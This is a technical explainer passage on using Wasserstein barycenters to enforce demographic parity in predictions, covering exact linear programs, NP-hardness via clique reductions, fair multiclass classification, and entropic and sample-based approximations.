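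Partial repair, which moves points only part of the way to the barycenter, shrinks the gap between groups' predictions. When it is applied to features instead, a model trained on them can exploit even a small gap if it separates the groups. In one of del Barrio and colleagues' examples, a feature is uniform between 10 and 11 in one group and between −11 and −10 in the other. After a repair that covers 95% of the distance, the groups still do not overlap, so a model can identify everyone's group. They propose "random repair" instead, in which each person's features move all the way to the barycenter with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise stay unchanged. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most $1-\lambda$, or 0.05 in the example, but chance decides whose features remain unrepaired.

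### Why correcting each coordinate fails

Suppose a college predicts whether applicants will accept an offer and whether they will complete the degree, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In group 1, half the applicants have predictions (0, 0) and half have (1, 1). In group 2, half have (0, 1) and half have (1, 0). Each prediction on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so correcting each coordinate separately changes nothing. But if the college requires a 1 on both predictions, it admits half of group 1 and nobody from group 2.

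On celebrity photographs and chest X-rays, Li and colleagues compared correcting the outputs jointly, with an approximate barycenter, to correcting each output separately. Joint correction left much less disparity at the same accuracy.

The four points are the corners of the square from the first section, so every coupling has the same expected squared distance and the barycenter is not unique. The squared Wasserstein distance is 1, so when the groups are the same size, joint parity adds ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25 to the mean squared error. The table shows two of the barycenters.

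| Matching | Partner of (0, 0) | Partner of (1, 1) | Common predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first coordinate | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, ½) and (1, ½) |
| Same second coordinate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, 0) and (½, 1) |

Any mixture of the two solutions is also a barycenter. The two solutions add the same error but affect applicants differently. Matching by the first coordinate preserves the model's predictions about accepting an offer and gives everyone the same predicted chance of completing the degree. Matching by the second preserves the predictions about completing the degree and gives everyone the same predicted chance of accepting an offer. The college can choose between them by giving slightly more weight to errors in the prediction it cares about more.

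Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If group 2 were at (0, 0.99) and (1, 0.01), the only optimal solution would be to match points by the first coordinate, but if it were at (0.01, 1) and (0.99, 0), the only optimal solution would be to match them by the second. A change of about 0.01 in the data can therefore move a fair prediction by about 0.7.

### Why sorting has no equivalent

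Pairing by rank requires an order, and points in the plane have no natural one. For example, neither (0, 1) nor (1, 0) comes before the other. A college could rank applicants by the sum of their two predictions, but applicants with predictions (0, 1) and (1, 0) would then tie even though they differ on both.

Part of the one-dimensional theory carries over to higher dimensions. When the starting distribution has a density, the transport map is the gradient of a convex function, and only one such gradient maps the first distribution to the second. On the line, this gradient is an increasing function, which sorting finds. Higher dimensions have no comparable shortcut because a person's best partner depends on where everybody else is, so finding the map requires solving an optimisation problem.

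### The exact linear program

Suppose there are $k$ groups with $n$ people each, and $x_{s,i}$ is the base prediction of person $i$ in group $s$. A tuple $j=(j_1,\dots,j_k)$ contains one person from every group. The linear program decides how much mass $P_j$ to give each tuple:

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_j P_j\,C_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j:\,j_s=i} P_j=\frac1n \quad\text{for every group } s \text{ and person } i.$$

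The constraints ensure that the tuples use each person's mass exactly once. The cost of a tuple is the weighted squared distance from its members to their weighted mean:

$$C_j=\sum_s p_s\,\|x_{s,j_s}-\bar x_j\|^2,\qquad \bar x_j=\sum_s p_s\,x_{s,j_s}.$$

The barycenter places mass $P_j$ at $\bar x_j$, which is the fair prediction for every member of the tuple. The program's minimum value is the cost of parity for the sample.

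No other distribution does better. Any candidate has a best coupling with each group, and for each point $y$ of the candidate, we can draw one person from every group among those coupled with $y$. These draws form tuples that satisfy the constraints. A tuple's weighted squared distance to a single point is smallest at the tuple's mean $\bar x_j$, so moving its mass from $y$ to $\bar x_j$ never increases the total weighted squared distance. *Discrete Wasserstein Barycenters* (Anderes, Borgwardt and Miller, 2015) used this argument to prove that every barycenter of finite samples puts all its mass on such means.

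The cost $C_j$ also equals the sum of $p_sp_t\|x_{s,j_s}-x_{t,j_t}\|^2$ over all pairs of groups. The program therefore minimizes the total over all these pairs, even when the best pairings of points for different pairs of groups conflict, as in the earlier hexagon.

Some optimal solution gives mass to at most $nk-k+1$ of the $n^k$ tuples. The program has $nk$ constraints, but $k-1$ are redundant because every group has the same total mass, which leaves $nk-k+1$ independent constraints. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than independent constraints. For three groups of 1,000 people, at most 2,998 of the billion tuples receive mass.

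Anderes and colleagues computed a barycenter of eight monthly distributions of demand for goods across nine Californian cities. There are about 43 million tuples, but only 12,870 distinct means, because the cities are the same every month. The barycenter used 63 of these means, just under the limit of 65.

Each point of a barycenter corresponds to exactly one point in every group. *On the Computational Complexity of Finding a Sparse Wasserstein Barycenter* (2019) uses this property to represent barycenters as lists of tuples. An employer can therefore explain a fair prediction by pointing to one counterpart in each of the other groups.

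Conversely, one person may belong to several tuples. As with tied predictions, parity then requires a random choice, here with probabilities proportional to the tuples' masses. Averaging the options breaks parity. In the college example, if the analyst splits everyone evenly between the two matchings and averages the results, group 1 ends up at (¼, ¼) and (¾, ¾) and group 2 at (¼, ¾) and (¾, ¼), so half the original disparity remains. When repairing data for training, del Barrio and colleagues keep every option as a separate weighted record, which avoids the random choice.

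### Two groups

With two groups, a tuple is a pair, and the program becomes ordinary optimal transport. It has $n^2$ variables, or $n_1n_2$ if the groups differ in size. The program uses only the squared distances between members of the two groups, so the number of coordinates hardly affects the computation. Two groups of 1,000 people have a million distances between them, whether each person has 2 coordinates or 200.

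Both members of each matched pair then receive the weighted average of their vectors, as in one dimension. If the groups are the same size, some optimal coupling always pairs people one to one, so the correction needs no randomness.

The solution applies only to people in the sample. To repair the features of new people, *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) fits a smooth map through the matched points. The map keeps the defining property of an optimal matching, which is that no exchange of destinations would reduce the total squared distance.

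An exact barycenter of a sample can also be far from the population barycenter. Li and colleagues quote a general bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between a sample of $n$ people and its population. With 20 coordinates, the bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many people.

### Many groups in few dimensions

With more groups, the full program soon has too many variables ($n^k$) to write down. *Wasserstein barycenters can be computed in polynomial time in fixed dimension* (Altschuler and Boix-Adserà, 2020) shows how to solve it without listing all the tuples.

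Their algorithm works on the dual program, which assigns a variable $u_{s,i}$ to each person. The program maximises the sum of the group averages of these variables, under the condition that the variables in a tuple never add up to more than the tuple's cost. There are only $nk$ variables but still $n^k$ conditions. However, a solver does not need to list all the conditions. It can start with trial values, look for the tuple that violates its condition most, adjust the values and repeat.

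Geometry makes this search fast. If all members of a tuple had to move to a fixed location $y$, the best tuple would consist of the person in each group with the lowest value of $p_s\|x_{s,i}-y\|^2-u_{s,i}$. Each group therefore divides the space into at most $n$ cells, one for each person who is the best choice somewhere. Overlaying the $k$ divisions produces smaller cells, and the best tuple is the same throughout each one, so the algorithm only has to check one tuple per small cell.

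In one dimension, each group makes at most $n-1$ cuts, so there are at most $nk-k+1$ intervals to check. In $d$ dimensions, there are on the order of $(nk)^d$ cells, and the total running time is $(nk)^d$ times a polynomial in the input size. A final linear program, restricted to the tuples the search found, gives the exact barycenter.

Altschuler and Boix-Adserà tested a variant on ten groups of 20 random points in the plane. The full program would have had about $10^{13}$ variables, but their code found the exact solution in about 50 seconds on an ordinary laptop. They caution that the code is not efficient beyond moderate sizes.

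The table compares the methods for groups of 1,000 people. The last two columns leave out the polynomial factor, so the real running times are considerably longer.

| Groups | Variables in the full program, any $d$ | $(nk)^d$ for $d=2$ | $(nk)^d$ for $d=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^6$ | $4\times10^6$ | $10^{66}$ |
| 3 | $10^9$ | $9\times10^6$ | $3\times10^{69}$ |
| 30 | $10^{90}$ | $9\times10^8$ | $3\times10^{89}$ |

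For two groups, ordinary optimal transport is the right choice in any dimension. For three groups, the full program is barely practical, because storing the costs alone takes about 8 gigabytes. An analyst working with 20 coordinates could draw 200 people from each group, which reduces the program to 8 million variables but makes the sample less representative. With two coordinates, the geometric algorithm can in principle use all 3,000 people.

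For 30 groups in the plane, only the geometric algorithm avoids an infeasibly large number of steps, but this problem is far larger than the one in the published test. With 30 groups and 20 coordinates, neither method is usable. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2021) proved in *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute* that no algorithm is efficient in both the number of groups and the dimension unless P = NP.

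### Assigning people to classes

The difficulty does not arise when the possible outputs are known in advance. Suppose a program assigns each CV to one of $c$ occupations and must assign the same share of every group to each occupation. The base prediction is a vector of $c$ probabilities, but the final output is one of $c$ labels. The common distribution therefore consists of $c$ shares, and there is no need to search for its support among $n^k$ means.

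Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, proved that the lowest error rate under parity is itself the value of a barycenter problem. Assigning label $i$ to someone with probabilities $r$ is wrong with probability $1-r_i$. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between $r$ and the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. With $\mu_s$ as the distribution of probability vectors in group $s$, the lowest error rate is therefore

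$$\min_q\ \sum_s \frac{p_s}{2}\,W_1(\mu_s,q),$$

where $q$ ranges over distributions on the $c$ labels and $W_1$ is the order-1 distance based on absolute differences.

The corresponding linear program needs one variable for each person and label. With 30 groups of 1,000 people each and five occupations, it has 150,000 variables instead of $10^{90}$. The groups affect each other only through the shares. The analyst can also let the shares differ between groups by up to a chosen tolerance.

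A small example shows what the exact solution can look like. It has three occupations and two equally large groups, each made up of two equally common types of CV.

| Type of CV | Probabilities | Label without parity | Label with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first half | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 1, second half | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group 2, first half | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
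| Group 2, second half | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 3 | 1 |

Parity raises the overall error from 32.5% to 45%, and no other fair rule has a lower error. However, all of the increase is in group 2, whose error rises from 35% to 60%, and half of its members receive a label that has only a 10% chance of being right. An analyst should therefore check the error in each group before using the solution, and consider allowing some deviation from parity.

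If the probabilities have a continuous distribution, the best fair classifier labels a new person by adding a fixed bonus to each occupation's probability and choosing the occupation with the highest total. The bonuses differ by group. In the example, bonuses of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 for group 2 produce the labels in the table. This rule extends the group-specific thresholds used in yes-or-no decisions to any number of classes.

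Parity still holds if the probabilities are inaccurate, and the error exceeds the best possible error by at most the average absolute error in the probabilities, summed over classes. Sampling adds a disparity of order $\sqrt{c/N_s}$, where $N_s$ is the number of people in the smallest group.

Xian and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, including one of 1.6 million Americans with five racial groups and five income brackets. The method reached lower disparity than FairProjection, the only other method they knew of for correcting a trained classifier with many groups and classes. Some disparity remained, especially on tasks with more groups and classes, and they suspect this is because the smaller groups had too little data.

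Assigning each label at the same rate in every group does not make the underlying probabilities fair. A recruiter who ranks candidates by their probability for one occupation, or combines several probabilities, needs the whole vectors to have the same distribution in every group, which again requires the unrestricted barycenter. Li and colleagues corrected the vectors approximately and then chose the most likely class. On a customer data set, this gave a better balance between accuracy and equal label rates than Xian and colleagues' method, which is guaranteed to be optimal only when the base probabilities are exact.

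The linear program can also handle other fairness requirements. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, use one to impose either parity or equal error rates across groups. Their method also works when a person's group hasn't been recorded, if a second model can predict group membership with well-calibrated probabilities.

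## Why exact computation becomes infeasible with many groups in many dimensions

An efficient method for computing the exact barycenter of many groups in many dimensions is unlikely to exist. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà proved that such a method would solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

### What the theorems state

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If the time grows with the cube of the size, doubling the input makes the algorithm take eight times as long. Adding just one item to the input can double an exponential running time.

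P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proof that the answer is yes. One example is deciding whether 1,000 people include 20 who all know one another. Given the names of the 20, we can verify the answer with 190 checks, one for each pair. Without the names, an exhaustive search may have to go through about $3\times10^{41}$ sets of 20. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

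The input to the barycenter problem consists of $k$ groups with at most $n$ points each, in $d$ dimensions. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà prove in their first theorem that computing the smallest weighted sum of squared distances is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in $n$, $k$, $d$ and the number of digits in the data. The problem remains NP-hard even if all groups have equal weight and every coordinate is 0 or 1.

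The theorem concerns a single number, which in the fairness problem is the cost of parity. Finding the barycenter is no easier, because a barycenter with a moderate number of points would let us compute its cost by solving $k$ ordinary transport problems, one for each group. Such a barycenter always exists, with at most $nk-k+1$ points, so the difficulty lies in finding it, not in writing it down. Continuous distributions can also have low-dimensional solutions. *The dimension of optimal plans in multi-marginal optimal transport* (2026) proves that if the groups have densities on bounded sets, the best joint matching lies on a $d$-dimensional set, however many groups there are, even though the space of all tuples has $dk$ dimensions.

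The problem is NP-hard only when the number of groups and the dimension can both grow. The linear program over tuples takes polynomial time in every dimension for any fixed number of groups, such as two. The geometric algorithm of Altschuler and Boix-Adserà takes polynomial time when the dimension is fixed, even if the number of groups grows.

Their other theorem is about approximate answers. A method has additive error $\varepsilon$ if its answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. If the cost of parity is 117, an additive error of 1 allows any answer from 116 to 118. Because $\varepsilon$ depends on the units, the theorem uses the ratio $R/\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the largest squared distance between any two points in the data. No algorithm, even one that uses random numbers and may fail a third of the time, achieves additive error $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in $n$, $k$,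 $d$, the number of digits and $R/\varepsilon$.

This theorem assumes that polynomial-time algorithms that use random numbers cannot solve every problem in NP. The assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but it is also standard.

### From barycenters to cliques

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every pair, such as 20 people who all know one another. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of size $k$ is a classic NP-hard problem. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà show how to turn any such question into a series of barycenter problems, so a fast barycenter algorithm would answer it.

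The argument uses the earlier linear program over tuples, which contain one point from every group. Suppose a fast algorithm could compute the barycenter's cost for any masses on the points. That cost is an average of tuple costs, so it is never lower than the cost of the cheapest tuple, and the two are equal when each group puts all its mass on its point in that tuple. The cheapest tuple's cost is therefore the minimum of the barycenter's cost over all choices of masses. Because the barycenter's cost is a convex function of the masses, any local minimum is also a global one, so a standard search method can find it with a polynomial number of calls to the algorithm instead of trying all $n^k$ tuples.

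Altschuler and Boix-Adserà call the problem of finding this cost Cheapest-Hub. Given $k$ sets of points, choose one point from each so that the sum of their squared distances to a common hub is as small as possible. The best hub is the mean of the chosen points $x_1,\dots,x_k$, and the sum is then

$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)\sum_i \|x_i\|^2-\frac2k\sum_{i<j}\langle x_i,x_j\rangle.$$

If all the points have the same length, the first term is fixed, and the best choice is the one with the largest total inner product. Encoding a graph therefore requires vectors whose inner products count edges.

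Edge-indicator vectors nearly do this. Each vertex gets a vector with one coordinate per edge, equal to 1 if the edge ends at that vertex and 0 otherwise. The table gives these vectors for a path with edges AB and BC, and for a triangle.

| | Path (edges AB, BC) | Triangle (edges AB, BC, CA) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Sum of the three inner products | 2 | 3 |

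Two different vertices have an inner product of 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. The sum is 3 for the triangle, which is a clique, and 2 for the path, which is not.

Using these vectors directly in Cheapest-Hub gives the wrong answer, for two reasons. First, B's vector is longer than the others in the path. The sum of squared distances to the mean is 4/3 for the path and 2 for the triangle, so the path looks better even though it is not a clique. Second, and more seriously, if each of the three sets contains all three vertices, we can choose B every time. The three points are then identical, so the sum is zero in either graph.

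The full proof deals with unequal lengths by using only regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number of edges, $D$. The clique problem is still NP-hard for these graphs. To remove the advantage of choosing the same vertex repeatedly, the proof gives each of the $k$ sets its own copy of the vertices and uses many more coordinates, one for every pair of copies and every choice of a vertex from each, or $\binom k2 n^2$ in total. If an edge of the original graph joins the two vertices, both of their vectors have a 1 in that coordinate. All other entries are 0.

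Every vector then has exactly $D(k-1)$ ones. Vectors from different copies share a single 1 if an edge joins their vertices, and none otherwise. Since no edge joins a vertex to itself, two copies of B share none and are now far apart. The sum of squared distances becomes

$$D(k-1)^2-\frac2k\times(\text{number of edges among the chosen vertices}).$$

For the triangle, with $D=2$ and $k=3$, there are 27 coordinates, and each vector has four ones. Choosing A, B and C gives $8-\tfrac23\times3=6$, while choosing B three times gives 8. A square also has $D=2$, but any three choices from it have at most two edges among them, so the lowest sum is $6\tfrac23$. In general, the lowest sum is $D(k-1)^2-k+1$ if the graph has a clique of size $k$, and at least $2/k$ more if it does not. Computing the lowest sum with an error below $1/k$ is therefore enough to determine whether the graph has a clique of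 size $k$.

### How much accuracy is out of reach

The gap of $2/k$ is tiny compared with the sum. Suppose 1,000 people each know exactly 100 others, and we want to know whether some 20 of them all know one another. The lowest sum is 36,081 if 20 such people exist and at least 36,081.1 if they do not. Distinguishing the two cases requires computing the lowest sum to an accuracy of about three parts in a million.

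However, no choice of points in this example has a sum above 36,100, so any joint matching of the groups, even a random one, is at most about 0.05% worse than the best. A random matching is therefore good enough for an employer, even though the exact solution is very hard to compute.

A bound on the ratio of the cost found to the lowest cost is therefore more useful than a bound on additive error. *Closing the Gap* (Wang and Xie, 2025) gives an algorithm that, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, finds a distribution whose cost is at most $1+\alpha$ times the lowest. Its running time is polynomial in $d$ and in $(nk)^{1/\alpha}$, so it is polynomial for any fixed $\alpha$.

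Wang and Xie argue that their algorithm does not contradict the earlier theorem, because hardness for additive error does not exclude guarantees on the ratio. The algorithm does show that Altschuler and Boix-Adserà overstated their result when they wrote that it prevents anyone from improving the best guarantee then known, a factor of 2, to $1+\varepsilon$.

A weaker version of the remark still holds. The lowest cost is never more than $R$, so a method with approximation ratio $1+\varepsilon/R$ has an additive error of at most $\varepsilon$. If its running time were also polynomial in $1/\alpha$, it would contradict the theorem on additive error. The running time must therefore rise steeply as $\alpha$ shrinks, as it does in Wang and Xie's algorithm, where $1/\alpha$ is an exponent. For the 1,000 people above, detecting the clique would need an exponent of about 360,000.

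### Other distances, equal masses and few points

Changing the distance does not remove the difficulty. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà proved the theorem on additive error for Wasserstein distances of every finite order from 1 upwards, including order 1, whose barycenter is less sensitive to outliers. The theorem also holds for other distances between points, such as the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates or the largest such difference.

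Distances based on absolute differences or on the largest difference need different vectors. In each coordinate of the original construction, at most two of the $k$ chosen vectors have a 1. With absolute differences and more than four sets, the best hub is therefore zero everywhere, and the objective value is the same whether or not the chosen vertices form a clique. With the largest difference, a hub with ½ in every coordinate is at distance ½ from every vector, so the objective value again doesn't depend on the edges. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà's replacement vectors also use the value −1.

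The proof uses points of unequal mass, whereas every person in a group counts equally in real samples. Additive approximation is still hard in the worst case with equal masses, because one can round each mass to a multiple of $1/N$ and replace a point of mass $m/N$ with $m$ points of mass $1/N$ very close together. For a large enough $N$, this changes the barycenter objective by less than $\varepsilon$ for every candidate distribution.

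Limiting the number of points in the common distribution creates a different difficulty. A college might, for example, want to offer only ten combinations of fee and scholarship. *On the Computational Complexity of Finding a Sparse Wasserstein Barycenter* proves that finding a barycenter with the fewest possible points is NP-hard, even for three groups in the plane. If the barycenter need not have the fewest points, the linear program for three groups finds one with at most $3n-2$ points in polynomial time.

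Izzo, Silwal and Zhou (2021), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Wasserstein Barycenter*, proved that when the number of points in the barycenter is limited, it is NP-hard even to get within a factor of 1.0013 of the optimal value. Their proof needs only one group. In that case the problem is k-means clustering, which replaces a cloud of points with a given number of centres at the smallest average squared distance. Earlier work had shown that k-means is NP-hard to approximate within this factor. Without the limit, a single group is its own barycenter, at distance zero. The result therefore does not conflict with Wang and Xie's algorithm, whose output may have many points.

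*A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (Cheng, Mo and colleagues, September 2026) proves a stronger bound for a related problem, clustering in which each group's share of every cluster must lie between set limits. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem can guarantee an approximation factor below 3, even for points on a line. Barycenters with a limited number of points are a special case that may be easier. The proof relies on overlapping groups, whereas the groups in a barycenter problem are separate. For barycenters without that limit, the paper still cites Altschuler and Boix-Adserà's theorem as the reason exact methods slow down so sharply as the dimension grows.

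### Which fairness problems are affected

The theorem does not affect most published fairness problems, because they involve single-number predictions or only two or three groups. It becomes relevant when an analyst corrects vectors for several attributes at once, because each combination of attribute values is a separate group. A continuous attribute such as age also creates many groups if each year counts as one. The table shows the number of tuples for a sample of 10,000 people in groups of roughly equal size.

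| Groups | People per group | Tuples |
|---|---|---|
| 2, such as men and women | 5,000 | $2.5\times10^7$ |
| 3 | 3,333 | $3.7\times10^{10}$ |
| 32, from five yes-or-no attributes | 312 | about $10^{80}$ |
| 50, one for each year of age from 18 to 67 | 200 | about $10^{115}$ |

The number of tuples alone does not make the problem hard. When predictions are single numbers, 32 groups also produce about $10^{80}$ tuples, but sorting the predictions finds the best tuples almost immediately. No similar shortcut works for all data when predictions have 20 coordinates.

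Very fine groups make the computation easy again, but the result is useless. If an analyst groups people by exact date of birth, most groups in a small sample contain one person. When every group has one member, there is only one tuple, its mean is the barycenter, and everybody gets the same prediction. An analyst who wants parity across ages therefore has to choose age bands. Wider bands make the computation easier and the estimates more reliable, but they ignore disparities within a band.

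Even for many groups in many dimensions, the theorem shows only that no efficient method works for all data. The proof uses very unusual data. In the example with 1,000 people, the squared distance between two points from different groups is always 3,798 or 3,800, so everyone is almost equally far from everyone in the other groups. Real predictions usually have more structure. For example, an applicant with a high predicted chance of completing a degree and finding a job is much closer to similar applicants in other groups than to those with low predicted chances.

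Some kinds of structure make the exact problem easy. If the groups' distributions have the same shape and differ only in their means, subtracting each group's mean and adding the overall mean gives the exact barycenter for any number of groups in any dimension. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà mention normal distributions as another tractable case and suggest looking for other common properties that help. One cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular data set has enough structure for an efficient exact method.

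### Wrong targets and wrong maps

The hardness of computing the barycenter limits how accurate a fair prediction can be, but it does not prevent parity. If an algorithm returns some other distribution $\nu$, the analyst can still move every group exactly onto $\nu$ by solving one ordinary transport problem per group. All groups then have the same distribution, so parity holds even if $\nu$ is a poor substitute for the barycenter.

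The choice of $\nu$ affects only accuracy. As in the proof of the main theorem, if the base predictor is the conditional mean, moving each group onto $\nu$ by the best coupling adds a mean squared error of $\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$. Approximation algorithms bound this sum, so if an algorithm guarantees a factor $c$, the error added by parity is at most $c$ times the minimum. For example, if the minimum is 0.40 and $c$ is 1.1, the added error is at most 0.44.

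An error in the transport maps is more serious because it can leave the groups with different distributions. The two groups of three people from the first section show the difference. Their base predictions are 30, 40 and 50 thousand in group 1 and 40, 60 and 80 thousand in group 2.

| | Group 1 after correction | Group 2 after correction | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barycenter, correct maps | 35, 50, 65 | 35, 50, 65 | 117 |
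| Wrong common target, correct maps | 40, 50, 60 | 40, 50, 60 | 133 |
| Barycenter, wrong map for group 2 | 35, 50, 65 | 35, 50, 70 | 96 |

The wrong target produces 14% more error than necessary, but no cut-off can separate the groups. With the wrong map, an employer with a cut-off of 68 accepts a third of group 2 and nobody from group 1. The wrong map also has the lowest error of the three corrections, because it moves the highest-paid member of group 2 less than parity requires. An analyst who compared the corrections only by prediction error would therefore choose the wrong map, even though it does not achieve parity.

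If a map misses its target by a root-mean-square distance of $\delta$, the group's corrected distribution is within a Wasserstein distance of $\delta$ of the target. Two groups with such maps can therefore be up to $2\delta$ apart. Even a small $\delta$ can change many decisions. If half the target's mass is at exactly 50 and the cut-off is 50, a map that sends that mass to 49.99 for one group puts half of that group below the cut-off.

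So when computing time is limited, an analyst should make sure the maps reach the common target before trying to improve the target itself. It is also possible to tell when the target is good enough, without knowing the exact barycenter. Any joint matching of all the groups also matches each pair of groups, and no matching of a pair can beat the best one. The cost of parity is therefore at least

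$$\sum_{s<t} p_s\,p_t\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\mu_t).$$

For 32 groups, computing this lower bound requires solving 496 two-group transport problems, each in polynomial time. If the cost of the chosen target is 5% above the bound, a better target can reduce the added error by at most about 5%. A larger gap does not necessarily mean the target is poor. In the earlier hexagon example, the bound is 0.33 and the exact minimum cost is 0.56, so even an optimal target is about 70% above the bound.

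Errors in extending the maps from the sample to new applicants can also break parity, even if the target is the exact barycenter.

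## Approximate barycenters computed from sample points

When there are too many groups and dimensions to compute the barycenter exactly, an analyst can use a common distribution that is nearly as good. Most methods for finding one work directly with the sample. Some fix a list of candidate points and choose how much mass to put on each, while others fix the masses and move the points. If the analyst then transports every group exactly onto the result, parity still holds, but accuracy is lower than it would be with the exact barycenter.

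### Choosing the masses of fixed points

Suppose the analyst lists $M$ candidate points $z_1,\dots,z_M$. The unknowns are the mass $a_l$ of each candidate and a coupling $\gamma_s$ between the candidates and each group:

$$\min_{a,\gamma\ge 0}\ \sum_s p_s\sum_{l,i}\gamma_{s,li}\,\|z_l-x_{s,i}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_l\gamma_{s,li}=\frac1{n_s},\qquad \sum_i\gamma_{s,li}=a_l.$$

The last constraint gives all groups the same target. This linear program has about $M$ variables per person. For 30 groups of 100 people and 3,000 candidates, that is 9 million variables, compared with $10^{60}$ in the program over tuples.

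A program of this size is still slow to solve. In 2014, Marco Cuturi and Arnaud Doucet proposed adding an entropy penalty of strength $\varepsilon$, which favours couplings that spread mass over many pairs. In 2015, Jean-David Benamou and colleagues solved the penalised problem with a simple iteration called iterative Bregman projections. Let $K_s$ be the matrix with entries $\exp(-\|z_l-x_{s,i}\|^2/\varepsilon)$. Starting with every entry of $u_s$ equal to 1, repeat

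$$v_s=\frac{1/n_s}{K_s^\top u_s},\qquad a=\prod_s (K_sv_s)^{p_s},\qquad u_s=\frac{a}{K_sv_s},$$

where the divisions, powers and products apply to each entry separately. The first step makes each coupling use every person's mass exactly once. The second takes a weighted geometric mean of the masses that the groups' couplings put on each candidate, and the third rescales the couplings to match it. One round needs about $2Mn_s$ multiplications per group, which graphics processors do quickly.

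The penalty distorts the computed barycenter. In the earlier example, the two groups' bell curves have means of 40 and 60 thousand and a standard deviation of 5 thousand. Their exact barycenter has the same standard deviation, but on a fine grid the iteration adds $\varepsilon/2$ to the variance, so $\varepsilon=32$ gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25+16}\approx6.4$ thousand. Moving both groups onto this wider target by ordinary transport adds 102 to the mean squared error, which is hardly more than the 100 added with the exact barycenter. But if the analyst corrects predictions by drawing from the penalised couplings, each prediction also receives random noise with a variance of 16, and the added error rises to 116. It is better to use the penalty only to find the target, and then solve an ordinary transport problem for each group.

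Some software instead penalises the difference between the coupling and a random pairing of the two distributions, as does *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*. This makes the barycenter too narrow. In the same example, the standard deviation falls to 3, and at $\varepsilon=50$ everybody has the same target salary. Wang and Xie mention a variant by Janati and colleagues that removes the bias and converges about as fast.

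A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the distortion but needs more rounds and can cause numerical errors. With $\varepsilon=1$, a distance of 30 thousand gives an entry of $e^{-900}$, or about $10^{-391}$, which a computer rounds to zero. Careful implementations avoid this by storing logarithms.

The other difficulty is choosing the candidates. A grid of predicted probabilities spaced 0.1 apart has 11 points for one prediction, 121 for two and about $7\times10^{20}$ for 20. Izzo and colleagues note that the number of candidates needed for a given precision generally grows exponentially with the dimension. Grids are therefore practical in two or three dimensions but not in 20.

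### Using the sample as the list of candidates

Steffen Borgwardt showed in 2022 that the analyst can use the sample points as candidates. This gives only $nk$ candidates in any dimension, and the best distribution on them has an objective value at most twice the minimum.

To see why, take any tuple with one person from each group, and draw one member at random with probabilities $p_s$. On average, this member's weighted squared distance to the whole tuple is exactly twice that of the tuple's mean. At least one member's weighted squared distance is therefore at most twice the mean's, and the analyst can move the tuple's mass to that member.

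The factor of 2 can be seen with two groups of equal size. If everyone adopts the first group's distribution, half the population stays put and the other half moves the full distance, so the mean squared distance moved is $\tfrac12W_2^2$, compared with $\tfrac14W_2^2$ at the barycenter. If each group consists of a single person, one at 40 and the other at 60, no distribution on the sample points achieves less than $\tfrac12W_2^2$.

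Larger samples often contain points near the means of matched points. In the example with salaries of 30, 40 and 50 in one group and 40, 60 and 80 in the other, the first group's distribution has an average squared distance of 233 from the two groups. The best distribution on the sample points is 40, 50 and 60, which reduces this to 133, 14% above the minimum of 117. Sample points are less likely to lie near the means in high dimensions, where the midpoint between two people is usually far from everybody else.

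Wang and Xie's algorithm fills these gaps by adding every average of $t$ sample points as a candidate, which lowers the guaranteed approximation factor to $1+1/t$. The proof extends the previous argument. If a random member of a tuple has an expected squared distance of $C$ from the tuple's mean, the average of $t$ independent draws has an expected squared distance of $C/t$.

When the $k$ groups have equal weights, the algorithm can average points from $t$ different groups, which lowers the factor to $1+\frac{k-t}{t(k-1)}$. For two groups and $t=2$, the factor is 1, so the result is exact. The table shows the trade-off for ten groups of 100 people.

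| Points averaged | Guaranteed factor | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 450,000 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 120 million |
| 5 | 1.11 | $2.5\times10^{12}$ |

Few analysts could go beyond $t=2$ on a problem of this size. A randomised version draws $t$ groups and averages only their points, so it needs just $n^t$ candidates. The same guarantee holds on average.

In practice, the results are much better than the guarantees. For ten images of nested ellipses with up to 192 points each, Wang and Xie found that the result with $t=2$ was almost indistinguishable from the exact barycenter. They also applied the method to 50 images of handwritten digits, for which the program over tuples could have about $10^{120}$ variables.

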